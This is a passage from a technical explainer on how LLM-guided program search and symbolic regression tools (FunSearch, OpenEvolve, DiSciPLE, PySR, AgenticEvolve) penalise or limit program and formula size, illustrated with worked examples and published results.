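Some later systems have kept FunSearch's method unchanged. CodePDE, in which language models write solvers for partial differential equations, uses a modified copy of DeepMind's *program_database.py* (2023), the file that stores and draws programs. The copy has four islands instead of ten and resets them every hour, but keeps the same clusters and the same length formula, with a temperature of 1. Such solvers are normally judged by numerical error, which is continuous, so the length preference probably has little effect in CodePDE.

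Rounding the scores before comparing them creates more ties, and is close to what Luke and Panait do with ranks. Rounded to three decimals, errors of 0.0313 and 0.0312 both become 0.031, so the program with 300 characters gets its advantage. But the boundaries are arbitrary. Errors of 0.0306 and 0.0314 also tie, while 0.0314 and 0.0316 do not, although they are closer together. Rounding also lets a shorter program win with a slightly worse score. The difference is never larger than one rounding step, so the step size sets how much accuracy the user will give up for shorter code.

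## How do length penalties and limits work?

A length penalty works even when scores are continuous and ties almost never occur. The search subtracts a fixed amount for every unit of length and then compares the results:

adjusted score = score − *c* × length

The coefficient *c* sets how many points a program loses per character. In the earlier example, one program has 300 characters and an error of 0.0313, and the other has 5,000 characters and an error of 0.0312. The score is again the negative of the error. If *c* is one ten-millionth of a point per character, the short program's adjusted score is −0.03133 and the long one's is −0.0317, so the short program ranks higher.

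A length penalty can favor short programs much more strongly than FunSearch does when it picks examples. FunSearch never makes the shortest program in a cluster more than 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the longest. Suppose a search draws programs in proportion to exp(score / *T*), with temperature *T* = 0.1, and subtracts 0.001 from the score for each character. Every 100 extra characters then divide a program's chance of being drawn by 2.7, so 500 extra characters divide it by about 150.

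### A coefficient that keeps the mean length steady

If *c* is too small, programs keep growing, and if it is too large, they shrink at the expense of the score. The value in between follows from the size evolution equation, in which selection changes the mean length by the covariance of length and fitness divided by the mean fitness. With a penalty, the covariance becomes

Cov(length, fitness − *c* × length) = Cov(length, fitness) − *c* × Var(length)

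Var is the variance, the mean of the squared lengths minus the square of the mean length. Selection leaves the mean length alone when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

*c* = Cov(length, fitness) / Var(length)

The four programs used earlier have lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Their squared lengths average 750 and the square of their mean length is 625, so the variance is 125. The covariance was 7.5, so *c* = 7.5 / 125 = 0.06.

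| Length | Fitness | Adjusted fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 30 | 2 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 40 | 3 | 0.6 | 30% |

With the penalty, the expected length of a parent is 2 + 8 + 3 + 12 = 25, the same as the population's mean length. Without it, the expected length was 28.75.

This coefficient is also the slope of the straight line that best fits the programs' fitness plotted against their length. In the example, the line predicts fitnesses of 1.1, 1.7, 2.3 and 2.9. The programs of length 20 and 40 are fitter than predicted, and the other two are less fit. The penalty therefore rewards programs that are fitter than usual for their length, so a long program can still do well.

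The search has to recompute *c* in every generation, because the covariance and the variance change as the population does. If short programs tend to score higher, the covariance is negative and so is *c*. The formula would then reward programs for being long, to stop the mean length from falling. A user who wants short code would set *c* to zero in that case.

The formula also assumes that rewriting does not change program length on average. If a language model adds five lines to every program it rewrites, the mean length in the example rises to 30 despite the penalty. To cancel the extra lines, the selected parents would have to average 20 lines, which requires *c* = 0.07. But the program of length 30 would then have an adjusted fitness of −0.1, and selection probabilities cannot be negative. A search that only compares programs with one another can use negative values, but the formula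 for *c* no longer holds exactly for such a search.

### When the penalty is too strong

With *c* = 0.11, the four programs have adjusted scores of −0.1, −0.2, −1.3 and −1.4, from shortest to longest. They now rank in order of length, and the program with the lowest fitness comes first. In a real search, a function that only returns zero could outscore every program that works.

A strong penalty can also block improvements that need several new lines before they raise the score. Suppose an idea takes ten lines and adds one point, but only when complete. At 0.06 points per line, the finished version gains 0.4, but a version with five of the lines loses 0.3. Genetic programming, which adds code in random pieces, may never get past the unfinished version. A language model is less affected because it can write all ten lines at once.

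Zhang and colleagues came across an extreme case by accident. Their system's best program, Omni, is a selection rule for symbolic regression. It chooses half of the parent formulas by their error on small subsets of the data and uses formula size only to break ties. On a small dataset, however, some subsets are empty. The code gives every formula an infinite error on an empty subset, so all formulas tie and the rule picks the smallest, however inaccurate it is.

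In the published code, the default settings leave 17 of the 50 subsets empty on a dataset with 50 training points, and none empty on a dataset with 169 or more. The smallest dataset in the search that produced Omni had 192 training points, so the evaluator could not have detected this fault. Zhang and colleagues replaced the empty subsets with random ones. On datasets with at most 100 training points, the repaired rule was more accurate and produced modestly larger formulas.

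Omni chooses the other half of the parents with a size penalty that grows during the run. It looks for formulas whose errors differ from those of the first parent, and penalizes larger ones more. The penalty for the largest formula rises from 0.25 to 0.5, on a scale where the similarity of the errors runs from 0 to 1. Large formulas therefore have a better chance of being chosen early in the run. The prompt had asked the model for selection pressure that varies over the run and for a preference for small formulas.

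### Charging for each part of a program

Penalties can also decide which programs a search looks at. In *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020) searched, without a language model, for small programs that classify the behaviour of animals and basketball players from tracking data. Each rule of their programming language has a cost, and a program's structural cost is the sum of the costs of the rules used to build it. The search minimises the structural cost plus the share of cases that the program gets wrong. If every rule cost 0.01, for example, adding five rules would lower the total only if it reduced the error rate by more than 5 percentage points.

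The search starts from an empty program and fills in one missing part at a time, so the structural cost can only rise. Shah and colleagues estimate an unfinished program's final error by putting a neural network in place of the missing parts and training it. A flexible network should do at least about as well as any code that could go there, so the estimate is optimistic. If the structural cost so far plus this estimate exceeds the total for the best finished program, the search can drop the unfinished program and every program that would be built from it.

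An LLM-guided search has no such shortcut, because the model rewrites whole programs and the next version may be longer or shorter. One of the programs by Shah and colleagues recognises when one mouse sniffs another with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a recurrent neural network. Another identifies which basketball player has the ball with an accuracy of 0.905, compared with 0.945 for the network. Both programs are a few lines long and easy to interpret. The basketball program computes roughly the distance between the players and the ball.

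### Stating a limit in the prompt

Genetic programming can enforce a maximum length by discarding every program that exceeds it. In an LLM-guided search, this would waste the model calls that generated those programs. But a language model can follow instructions, so the user can state the limit in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues put their 30-line limit in the system prompt, which comes before every request, so it applies when the model writes the first programs, combines two parents or alters the best program. The request to combine two parents also lists each parent's line count next to its score. A separate list of desirable properties, which they call domain knowledge, includes clear and concise logic.

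A limit is easier to choose than a penalty coefficient, because a user may have a fair idea of how much code a person can read but not of how many points a line is worth. But a limit does not reward a program for being shorter than the maximum, so a 10-line program gets no advantage for its length over a 29-line one if both are within the limit. The user also has to set the limit before knowing how much code the problem needs.

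Models also do not always stay within the line limit. The best programs from the complete system had a median length of 48 lines with GPT-4.1 Mini and 47 with GPT-5 Mini, both more than 1.5 times the limit.

### Selecting on score and length together

For this reason, Zhang and colleagues also use length when they decide which programs survive. In every generation, the system merges 20 old programs with up to 20 new ones. One program "weakly dominates" another if its score is at least as high and it has no more lines. A program loses points for every program that dominates it, and loses more if the two are similar. The system keeps the 20 programs that lost the fewest points.

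The similarity measure, CodeBLEU, is a weighted sum of four comparisons. Two count the tokens that the programs share, one of them giving some tokens more weight. The other two compare the syntax trees and the way data flows between variables. The following example has invented numbers:

| Program | Score | Lines | Dominated by | Similarity to these | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 48 | none | | 0 |
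| B | 0.85 | 30 | none | | 0 |
| C | 0.84 | 60 | A and B | 0.9 and 0.4 | −1.3 |
| D | 0.80 | 50 | A and B | 0.3 and 0.2 | −0.5 |

If the search can keep only three programs, it drops C. C scores higher than D, but it mostly repeats A's code, while D may contain an idea that the others lack.

This method doesn't require deciding how many points a line of code is worth, but it protects the shortest programs as well as the highest-scoring ones. Only a program of the same length can dominate the shortest program in the population, so a very short program can survive with a terrible score. Zhang and colleagues' system occasionally adds such a program itself, because it substitutes a simple standard rule of about ten lines when the model returns no usable code. If nothing else in the population is that short, this rule could stay for the rest of the run and be chosen as a parent, since the system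 draws one of the two parents at random from the survivors. Requiring a minimum score would prevent this.

At the other extreme, the highest scorer survives even if it has 200 lines, because no program with a lower score can dominate it. The system returns the program with the highest score from any generation, regardless of length, which probably explains part of the overshoot beyond 30 lines. A user who cared more about length could pick a shorter survivor, such as B in the example, which scores 0.01 points lower but is 18 lines shorter.

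### Results with and without length control

Each run of Zhang and colleagues' system lasted 20 generations. In each generation, the model wrote 19 selection rules by combining two parents and one by altering the best rule so far. To score a rule, the system used it in a complete symbolic regression search, with 100 formulas and 30 generations, on each of four datasets. The score was the average R² on data held out from the search, where R² is the share of the variation in the data that the resulting formula explains. Each test took hundreds of seconds on average, so they ran each variant only three times.

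The researchers switched off three features in various combinations. Domain knowledge is the list of desirable properties in the prompt. Semantic guidance pairs parents that do well on different datasets and shows the model their scores on each one. Bloat control is the length control described above. The clearest comparisons are between variants that differ in bloat control and have no semantic guidance:

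| Model | Domain knowledge | Bloat control | Median score | Median lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | yes | yes | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 43 ± 16 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | yes | no | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 80 ± 9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | no | yes | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 41 ± 21 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | no | no | 0.75 (one run) | 222 (one run) |
| GPT-5 Mini | yes | yes | 0.85 ± 0.01 | 50 ± 6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | yes | no | 0.85 ± 0.01 | 124 ± 64 |
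| GPT-5 Mini | no | yes | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 36 ± 12 |
| GPT-5 Mini | no | no | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 211 ± 122 |

Bloat control shortened the best programs by 46% to 83%, and the median scores in each pair differed by at most 0.01. The pattern held in another experiment, where the model combined parents less often and altered the best rule more often. The best program there had 48 lines with bloat control and 101 without, and both scored 0.82.

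A model could meet a line limit by packing more code into each line, but token counts fell as well, so the programs did become smaller. Shorter programs also reduce the number of tokens the search uses, because every parent program goes into a prompt. The variant with 222 lines finished only one of its three runs within 24 hours.

Removing the domain knowledge made programs much longer only when bloat control was also off. With GPT-5 Mini, the median rose from 124 lines to 211 without bloat control, but fell from 50 to 36 with it. With bloat control on, the median rose in only one case, when removing only the domain knowledge from the complete system with GPT-4.1 Mini caused a small increase from 48 lines to 55. The domain knowledge includes a request for concise code, which may have limited program length when nothing else did. But it also lists five other properties and comes with a more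 detailed template, and any of these could have had the same effect.

Every variant that Zhang and colleagues tested without bloat control also lacks semantic guidance, so the effect of bloat control alone in the complete system is unknown. With GPT-5 Mini, the median length was 47 lines for the complete system and 50 lines without semantic guidance, which suggests that the guidance has little influence on length as long as bloat control is on.

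The variants without bloat control also use a different survival rule. They replace the whole population except the top program, instead of merging old and new programs and keeping the best 20. This change could explain some of the difference in length. A fairer control would merge the two generations in the same way and select on score alone. Zhang and colleagues also do not say whether these variants kept the 30-line instruction in the prompt, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from the prompt and how much from the survival rule.

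The search optimized the same scores that the table lists. Zhang and colleagues tested some of the best rules on 116 other datasets, but did not use those datasets to compare rules from runs with and without bloat control. The table can therefore show that short programs reach the same score during the search, but not that they do as well on new problems.

Zhang and colleagues also say that bloat control makes the search more effective, but the median scores with and without it are nearly the same. With three runs per variant, a small difference in either direction would be hard to detect.

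### Reserving places for short programs

A search can also keep short programs by making them compete only with one another. Many systems store programs in a grid called a MAP-Elites archive. Each axis of the grid is a feature of the programs, and each cell keeps only the highest-scoring program with that combination of features.

OpenEvolve, an open-source alternative to AlphaEvolve, has a built-in axis called "complexity", which is simply the length of the code. Its documentation divides this axis into ten levels in an example. Suppose the programs range from 500 to 5,500 characters, so that each level covers 500 characters:

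| Program | Characters | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 700 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Q | 900 | 0.78 | 1 |
| R | 3,200 | 0.90 | 6 |

If length is the only axis, P displaces Q, and R affects neither. A search that kept only the best program overall would have lost P. The archive keeps P available as an example for later prompts, and the user can compare the best program at each length when the search ends.

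The axis protects long programs as well as short ones. A program of 5,400 characters with a score of 0.60 keeps its place if nothing else in level 10 beats it. Length therefore has no effect within a cell, and a user who wants shorter code has to add a rule. OpenEvolve lets users write their own rule for replacing the program in a cell, and its documentation gives one that accepts a new program with an equal score. Accepting an equal score only when the new program is shorter would add a tie-break on length to every cell.

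An archive can still slow growth, depending on how the search picks parents from it. *CodeEvolve* describes one option, which is to pick evenly from all filled cells. A long program is then no more likely to be picked than a short one, even if long programs score higher, so selection stops pushing length up. The model can still add code when it rewrites a program.

Using several axes at once weakens competition between programs. OpenEvolve's example combines ten levels of length with 20 of performance and 15 of memory use, which makes 3,000 cells. Another example in the documentation limits the population to 500 programs. With 500 programs in 3,000 cells, most would have a cell to themselves and would never have to beat another program.

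Length is also not an obvious choice of archive axis. CodeEvolve lets the user choose the features, but the recommended ones are score and evaluation time, which reserve places for fast programs rather than short ones. In CodeEvolve's experiments, the archive was important for the best results, but because length was not a recommended axis, this is little evidence about whether a length axis helps.

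### Asking a model to judge simplicity

Counts of characters or lines are easy to game, as the one-line version of the bin packing heuristic showed. A language model that reads the program could detect that the code is cramped or that most of its logic is hidden inside an `eval` call.

OpenEvolve can optionally ask a model to assess the quality of the code. In the documentation's example, the model remarks that the code is correct but could use better variable names. OpenEvolve adds the remark to the next prompt, together with messages such as a warning about an unused variable. This gives the model that writes the next version advice it can act on, whereas a penalty only changes which programs it receives as examples.

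The assessment could also be a number that counts towards the score. The user would then have to decide how many points a mark for simplicity is worth, which is the same problem as choosing *c*. A grader's marks also vary, so a search that keeps the programs with the highest marks will tend to keep those whose marks are too high by chance. Suppose ten programs are equally simple and a grader marks them out of ten with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest mark will be about 1.5 points too high on average. If the grader marked each program three times and the search used the average, the excess would fall to about 0.9, but this would take three times as much grading.

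Comments can also mislead a grader that reads them. A program whose comments call it minimal and elegant may get a better mark than the same code without the comments, and a search would then favour such comments. Removing comments before grading would prevent this, but it would also remove explanations that help a human reader.

### Simplifying every candidate

The measures so far influence what the model writes or decide which programs to keep, but a search can also shorten each new program before storing it. *DiSciPLE* (Mall, Phoo and colleagues, 2025) does this in a search for programs that estimate population density, poverty and vegetation mass from satellite images. Its simplifying step does not use a language model.

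Each program in their search computes a list of features from an image, and linear regression then finds the weight of each feature in the prediction. Suppose the model writes this program, in which `segment` marks the parts of the image that show a given thing:

```python
def features(image):
  roads = segment(image, "highway")
  homes = segment(image, "residential building")
  trees = segment(image, "forest")
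  gap = distance(roads)
  return [homes.mean(), roads.mean(), trees.mean()]
```

The simplifier first deletes lines whose results nothing uses, such as the line that computes `gap` here. It repeats this check until every remaining line contributes to the returned list, so if only the `gap` line had used `roads`, the simplifier would have deleted `roads` as well.

It then looks at the weights and drops every feature whose weight is below 5% of the largest. If the weights are 2.0 for homes, 0.9 for roads and 0.04 for trees, the threshold is 0.1 and the trees go. This leaves the line that computes `trees` without a use, so a second round of the first step deletes it too:

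```python
def features(image):
  roads = segment(image, "highway")
  homes = segment(image, "residential building")
  return [homes.mean(), roads.mean()]
```

Deleting unused lines does not change a program's behaviour as long as those lines only compute a value, but dropping a feature changes the predictions at least slightly. Mall and colleagues limit this risk by simplifying the program before the evaluator scores it. A program that loses something important gets a low score and is less likely to become a parent.

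Mall and colleagues used a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and ran the search for 15 generations of 100 programs each. For population density, they started with a basic version of the search and added three components one after another. The error is the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual density, so lower is better. The last column is for regions outside the training area.

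| Version | Error, same area | Error, other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic search, one feature per program | 0.3159 | 0.4835 |
| + list of features | 0.2906 | 0.4258 |
| + critic | 0.2873 | 0.4184 |
| + simplifier | 0.2607 | 0.3807 |

The critic prompts the model with the kinds of land on which a program does badly, to get a better version. The simplifier reduced the error by about 9% both within the same area, where its gain was the largest of the three, and elsewhere, where it was the second largest.

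Mall and colleagues suggest that the simplifier helps by removing irrelevant features that would distract the model when it combines two programs. Another possible reason is that a regression with fewer features is less likely to fit noise in the training data. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the simplifier affects both the code in the prompts and the final regression. Running the simplifier only on the final program would show how much of the gain comes from the regression. The comparison also includes errors but not program sizes.

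The 5% rule also has a weakness, because the size of a weight depends on the units of the feature. Suppose one feature is the share of the image that buildings cover, between 0 and 1, with a weight of 2, and another is the distance to the nearest road in metres, between 0 and 5,000, with a weight of −0.001. The distance can change the prediction by up to 5 and the buildings by only 2, yet the rule would drop the distance because the size of its weight is below the threshold of 0.1. If the distance were measured in kilometres, its weight would be −1 and the rule would keep it. Rescaling all features to the same range before comparing their weights would avoid the problem.

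## How does symbolic regression trade accuracy against complexity?

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits data. Its users usually want to read the formula, so researchers in this field were weighing size against accuracy long before language models wrote programs. Prediction errors almost never tie, so using size only as a tiebreaker would have little effect. The usual method is to keep the most accurate formula of each size during the search and choose among those formulas at the end.

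### Counting the parts of a formula

The standard measure of a formula's complexity is the number of nodes in its tree. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, report several searches that found this formula for the rate at which the amount *A* of a chemical changes at time *t*:

*A* × (0.06226 × log(*t* + 1.061) − 0.1400)

It has 10 nodes: five operators (two multiplications, a subtraction, an addition and a logarithm), two variables and three constants.

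PySR, an open-source symbolic regression package by Miles Cranmer, measures complexity this way. According to PySR's *Features and Options*, every operator, constant and variable counts as 1 by default, but users can change the weights. If a logarithm counted as 3, the formula above would have a complexity of 12.

Weights cannot capture everything that makes a formula hard to read. Few people could sketch sin(cos(exp(*x*))), yet it has only four nodes, one more than *x* + 3. PySR also lets users restrict how operators combine. They can forbid a cosine inside a sine, or allow only a single constant or variable as an exponent, which permits (*x* + 3)^5.5 but not 5.5^(*x* + 3). The documentation recommends such limits for getting more interpretable formulas.

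The count also depends on how a formula is arranged. The chemical law in its original form has 14 nodes:

−0.1363 × *A* + 0.06226 × *A* × log(0.9425 × *t* + 1)

Both versions give the same values, apart from rounding. In the longer one, 0.1363 is the rate at which the chemical disappears when *t* is zero, because the logarithm is then zero. In the shorter one, the constant 0.1400 combines all three original constants and has no such meaning. A search that minimises nodes will choose the shorter version.

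### Building a Pareto front

A formula is on the Pareto front if no other formula is at least as good on both size and loss (prediction error) and better on at least one. If the formulas are sorted by size, with lower loss first among equal sizes, the front consists of each formula whose loss is lower than that of every formula before it.

| Size | Loss | On the front? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | yes |
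| 3 | 4 | yes |
| 3 | 6 | no, the other formula of size 3 has a lower loss |
| 5 | 0.50 | yes |
| 7 | 0.70 | no, size 5 has a lower loss |
| 9 | 0.45 | yes |
| 12 | 0.45 | no, size 9 has the same loss |
| 15 | 0.40 | yes |

Five of the eight formulas remain. Choosing among them requires deciding how much added accuracy justifies an extra node, but nobody has to decide this before the search.

Some searches also use the Pareto front to choose parents. Zhang and colleagues describe the Pareto tournament, which draws a random pool of formulas and selects all those on the pool's own front. A double tournament selects by accuracy first, then favours the smaller of the winners.

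### The law of the double pendulum

Schmidt and Lipson (2009) made the front well known outside genetic programming with *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*. They used motion tracking to record simple mechanical devices, including a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another). They then searched for expressions of a physical law of each system, such as the conservation of energy.

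Their search began with random combinations of arithmetic operators, functions such as sine and cosine, constants and the measured variables. For each system, it returned about ten formulas of different sizes, each the most accurate it had found at that size, and the researchers picked the final one by hand. They measured accuracy on data held out from the search.

Schmidt and Lipson found that the front tends to have a "cliff", a formula size at which accuracy jumps and beyond which larger formulas are only slightly more accurate. In all their experiments, the formula at the cliff was an exact physical law, such as the energy law of the double pendulum.

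The size of a law depends on the available operators. The energy law of a single pendulum, *ω*² − *k* cos *θ*, has 8 nodes, where *ω* is the angular velocity and *θ* is the angle. When Schmidt and Lipson removed sine and cosine, the search returned *ω*² + *k*₁*θ*² − *k*₂*θ*⁴, which has 15 nodes and approximates the cosine with a polynomial. The complexity at which accuracy jumps therefore depends partly on which operators the user chose.

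*Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"* (Hillar and Sommer, 2012) argues that accuracy could not have singled out these laws in the way the article described. The article's measure takes the ratio of the changes in two variables and compares its value in the data with the value derived from the formula. For systems with more than two variables, the derivation already uses the measured ratio, so the two values are always equal and every formula gets a perfect score.

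Hillar and Sommer suspect that the experiments used a different measure, under which any function of the energy, such as its square, would score as well as the energy itself. They suggest that the search may have found the plain energy because it allowed only small trees. If so, the size limit was partly responsible for the result that the paper credits to the accuracy measure. They also argue that the measure has laws of physics built into it, although Schmidt and Lipson said that their algorithm used no prior knowledge of physics.

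Hillar and Sommer say that *Science* rejected the comment. They first made their criticism in *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal that year.

### How PySR searches

By default, PySR evolves 31 populations of 27 formulas each, according to its *API Reference*. To choose a parent, it draws 15 formulas and takes the best one 98.2% of the time. It then makes a random change, such as adding a node or swapping an operator, and sometimes tunes the constants numerically. Adding a node is nearly three times as likely as deleting one (weights of 2.47 and 0.87), so these two changes alone would make formulas grow.

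PySR also keeps a "hall of fame" of the best formula found so far at each size up to a maximum, 30 nodes by default. After each round, it compares the populations with the hall of fame and copies some of the stored formulas back into the populations. The hall of fame therefore protects short formulas as an archive with length as its axis does.

PySR also has a setting for an ordinary length penalty, but its default is zero. Instead, PySR tracks how common each size is and penalizes formulas of common sizes. This "adaptive parsimony" has an exponential weight with a default scaling of 1,040. If this means multiplying the loss by exp(1040 × *f*), where *f* is the share of formulas of that size, the multiplier for a size with a 3.1% share is 2.8 times the multiplier for a size with a 3.0% share.

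Adaptive parsimony favours formulas of whatever sizes are less common in the populations, whether small or large. If 25-node formulas fill the populations, it helps 7-node ones, and if 7-node formulas are too common, it helps longer ones. This is meant to keep the search working on all sizes at once, so that every point on the front has a chance to improve. The documentation recommends raising its scaling if only the most complex formulas are improving.

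### Choosing one formula from the front

After the search, PySR gives each formula on the front a score, the drop in the logarithm of the loss per added node, compared with the next smaller formula on the front:

score = ln(previous loss / loss) / (size − previous size)

By default, it discards every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest and picks the highest score among the rest. For the front built above, the lowest loss is 0.40, so the cutoff is 0.60:

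| Size | Loss | Score | Within the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 4 | 0.458 | no |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.040 | yes |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.026 | yes |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.020 | yes |

PySR would pick the expression of size 5. Going from size 3 to size 5 adds two nodes and reduces the loss by a factor of eight, while going from size 5 to size 15 adds ten nodes and reduces it by only a fifth.

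The cutoff matters when the first improvement is the steepest. Suppose formulas of sizes 1, 3 and 9 have losses of 10, 1 and 0.1. Size 3 has the highest score, but its loss is ten times the lowest, so the cutoff excludes it and PySR picks size 9.

A linear length penalty gives different answers for the original front, depending on how much it adds to the loss per node. The lowest total in each column is in bold:

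| Size | Loss | 0.001 per node | 0.01 per node | 0.02 per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.001 | 10.01 | 10.02 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.003 | 4.03 | 4.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.55 | **0.60** |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.459 | **0.54** | 0.63 |
| 15 | 0.40 | **0.415** | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The size-5 expression has the best penalized score at any penalty between 0.0125 and 1.75 per node, a 140-fold range, while the size-9 expression is best only between about 0.008 and 0.0125. A user who chose a penalty without seeing the front would therefore most likely get size 5 as well, unless the penalty was very small.

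A linear penalty can also make some formulas on the front impossible to choose. If the size-9 formula had a loss of 0.47 instead of 0.45, it would still be on the front. But it would beat the size-5 formula only at penalties below 0.0075 and the size-15 formula only at penalties above about 0.012, so no penalty would select it.

Unlike a linear penalty, PySR's scores don't need rescaling when the units of the data change, because they depend only on ratios of losses.

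### Language models that propose formulas

Random changes to a tree make no use of what is known about chemistry or physics. A language model can use such knowledge to propose formulas that resemble known laws. LLM-SR, from 2025, applies the same loop as FunSearch to this task. The model writes a formula as a short program with blanks for the constants, and a numerical routine fits the constants to the data before the evaluator scores the result. For the chemical law, the program might look like this:

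```python
def equation(t, A, params):
  return A * (params[0] * np.log(t + params[1]) - params[2])
```

The model only has to find the form of the law, and the routine finds the constants 0.06226, 1.061 and 0.1400. This makes the Pareto front a fairer comparison, since the model's bad guesses at constants don't make a good form score below a worse one.

This works only if the fitting routine succeeds. Peng and colleagues used a law of population growth with a periodic term, sin(*ωt*), as one of their problems. When a search used the plain form of the law and left the routine to fit *ω*, the routine settled on a wrong frequency. The error was between 0.93 and 0.97, on a scale where always predicting the average scores 1, so a search that relied on this score would have dropped the correct law.

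LaSR keeps PySR's evolutionary search and, as Peng and colleagues describe it, adds changes guided by a language model and a library of concepts in plain language. SR-Scientist gives a single language-model agent one tool for analysing the data and another for testing formulas.

Peng and colleagues' own system, AgenticEvolve, runs three agents in parallel. Each agent works in one long conversation, editing a program and running up to ten experiments before submitting the program to the evaluator. On the population problem, the agents tried a range of frequencies, fitted the other constants for each, and wrote the best frequency into the program as a fixed number. Two of the three agents had the exact law in their first submission.

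### Fitting the data and finding the law

A formula can predict well without being the law that generated the data. LLM-SRBench, a 2025 collection of equation-discovery problems, measures numerical accuracy and also uses a language model to judge whether a formula has the right structure. Peng and colleagues used twelve of its problems, drawn from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. They chose laws of moderate complexity in which every term mattered for the fit, and replaced the language-model judge with a script that compared formulas algebraically.

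Peng and colleagues ran five methods once on each problem, with formulas limited to 30 nodes. One method was a version of AgenticEvolve whose agents could not run experiments. All the methods except PySR used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. During the search, the evaluator in these four methods scored only accuracy, so a 12-node formula had no advantage over a 29-node formula with the same error. Size affected the score only at the end, when the researchers built a Pareto front for each run and applied PySR's rule.

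A formula counted as exact if it matched the law after rearranging its constants. The second category allowed extra terms if each changed the output by less than a thousandth of the target's standard deviation. The third column below counts both categories. The accuracy test used data from outside the training range.

| Method | Accurate on new data | Exact law | Exact or negligible extra terms | Mean nodes | Cost |
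|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | 12 | 6 | 11 | 21.0 | $6.54 |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | 8 | 5 | 6 | 22.8 | $12.12 |
| SR-Scientist | 8 | 4 | 6 | 20.3 | $6.59 |
| LLM-SR | 3 | 0 | 3 | 24.7 | $111.34 |
| PySR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 24.8 | none for a language model |

Several formulas passed the accuracy test with the wrong structure. One problem asks for the acceleration of an oscillator at position *x* and time *t*, and the law is:

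−1.154 × *x* × (1 + exp(−|*x*|)) + 0.4226 × sin(*t*)

AgenticEvolve found the true formula with 14 nodes. The version without experiments chose a 29-node formula that replaces the exponential with a power of |*x*| and two extra sine terms. This formula passed the test with an error of about two billionths, but it would give a physicist the wrong idea of the force on the oscillator.

In these results, formulas that match the true law tend to be shorter. Of the 60 formulas that the five methods chose, the 16 exact ones average about 17 nodes, and the 33 that missed the law average about 25. This is what one would expect if a formula with the wrong form needs extra terms to compensate. It supports the preference for small formulas, at least when the data contain almost no noise, as here.

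However, size alone is not enough to identify the law. On the oscillator problem, SR-Scientist selected 0.09518*x*³ − 1.699*x* + 0.4630 sin(*t*), which also has 14 nodes but has an error of 0.0054.

The comparison between methods is weaker evidence because each method ran only once per problem and the developers of the winning system ran the test. PySR took 8 minutes for all twelve problems, versus more than five hours for AgenticEvolve and about 75 hours for LLM-SR, so a longer PySR run might have done better. AgenticEvolve's agents and SR-Scientist could also examine the training data, while LLM-SR and the version without experiments received only the scores.

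### When the choice goes wrong without noise

In seven of the runs, the search found the exact law, but PySR's rule chose a longer formula with negligible extra terms. Five of these runs were AgenticEvolve's.

On the chemical problem from the start of this section, the exact law had 10 nodes and an error of 2.126 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the rule chose a formula with 16 nodes and an error of 2.123 × 10⁻¹⁵. The 0.14% difference is rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. The exact law was the smallest formula the agents had submitted, so there was no smaller one to compare it with, and its score was zero by definition. Any larger formula with a slightly lower error therefore had a positive score and beat it.

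A simple fix would be to include a constant formula among the candidates before applying the rule. A constant has one node and an error of 1 on this scale, so the exact law would score ln(1 / (2.126 × 10⁻¹⁵)) / 9, or about 3.75, and the 16-node formula would score at most about 0.0002. PySR's own searches rarely have this problem because they try many formulas, including tiny ones.

LLM-guided program search is more exposed to this problem, since it tests fewer programs and has no natural equivalent of a constant. In the previous section's invented example, one program has 30 lines and scores 0.85, and the other has 48 lines and scores 0.86. If these were the whole front and the loss were 1 minus the score, the rule would pick the longer program, because there is no simpler program to compare the shorter one with.

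The 1.5 cutoff can also be too strict when errors are tiny. On the population problem, SR-Scientist found the exact law, but the law's error was more than 1.5 times the lowest in that run. The rule excluded it and selected a formula that replaces *t* with *t* − sin(*κ*(*t* − 1)) / *κ*, where *κ* is about 532. This substitution improves the fit by imitating the rounding of the times stored in the data file, which is unrelated to how the population grows.

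An absolute tolerance would avoid both problems. For example, if the user knows the data are accurate to one part in a million, the search can return the smallest formula whose error is within that limit.

### How noise moves the cliff

Random measurement errors add roughly the same amount to the loss of every formula, because no formula can predict them. This hides differences between good formulas. In the following example, the true law has 9 nodes and a 5-node formula approximates it:

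| Formula | Size | Loss without noise | Loss with noise variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude formula | 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Approximation | 5 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| True law | 9 | 0.0001 | 0.1001 |

Without noise, the true law is the only formula within 1.5 times the lowest loss, so PySR's rule picks it. With noise, that cutoff rises to about 0.15 and the approximation's loss falls within it. The approximation's score of 1.03 is higher than the true law's 0.08, so the rule picks the approximation. The rule switches when the noise variance exceeds about 0.08, twice the approximation's error without noise.

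More data would not change this choice, because PySR's score depends on the ratio of the losses and not on the number of data points. It would, however, make the evidence for the true law overwhelming. With 1,000 points and normally distributed noise, the data would be about e¹⁶⁸ times as likely under the true law as under the approximation.

A statistical test that accounts for the number of points would choose the true law here. PySR can smooth noisy data before the search, though this can remove a small real effect along with the noise. Users can also inspect the whole front themselves, as Schmidt and Lipson did.

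### When the shortest good fit is not the law

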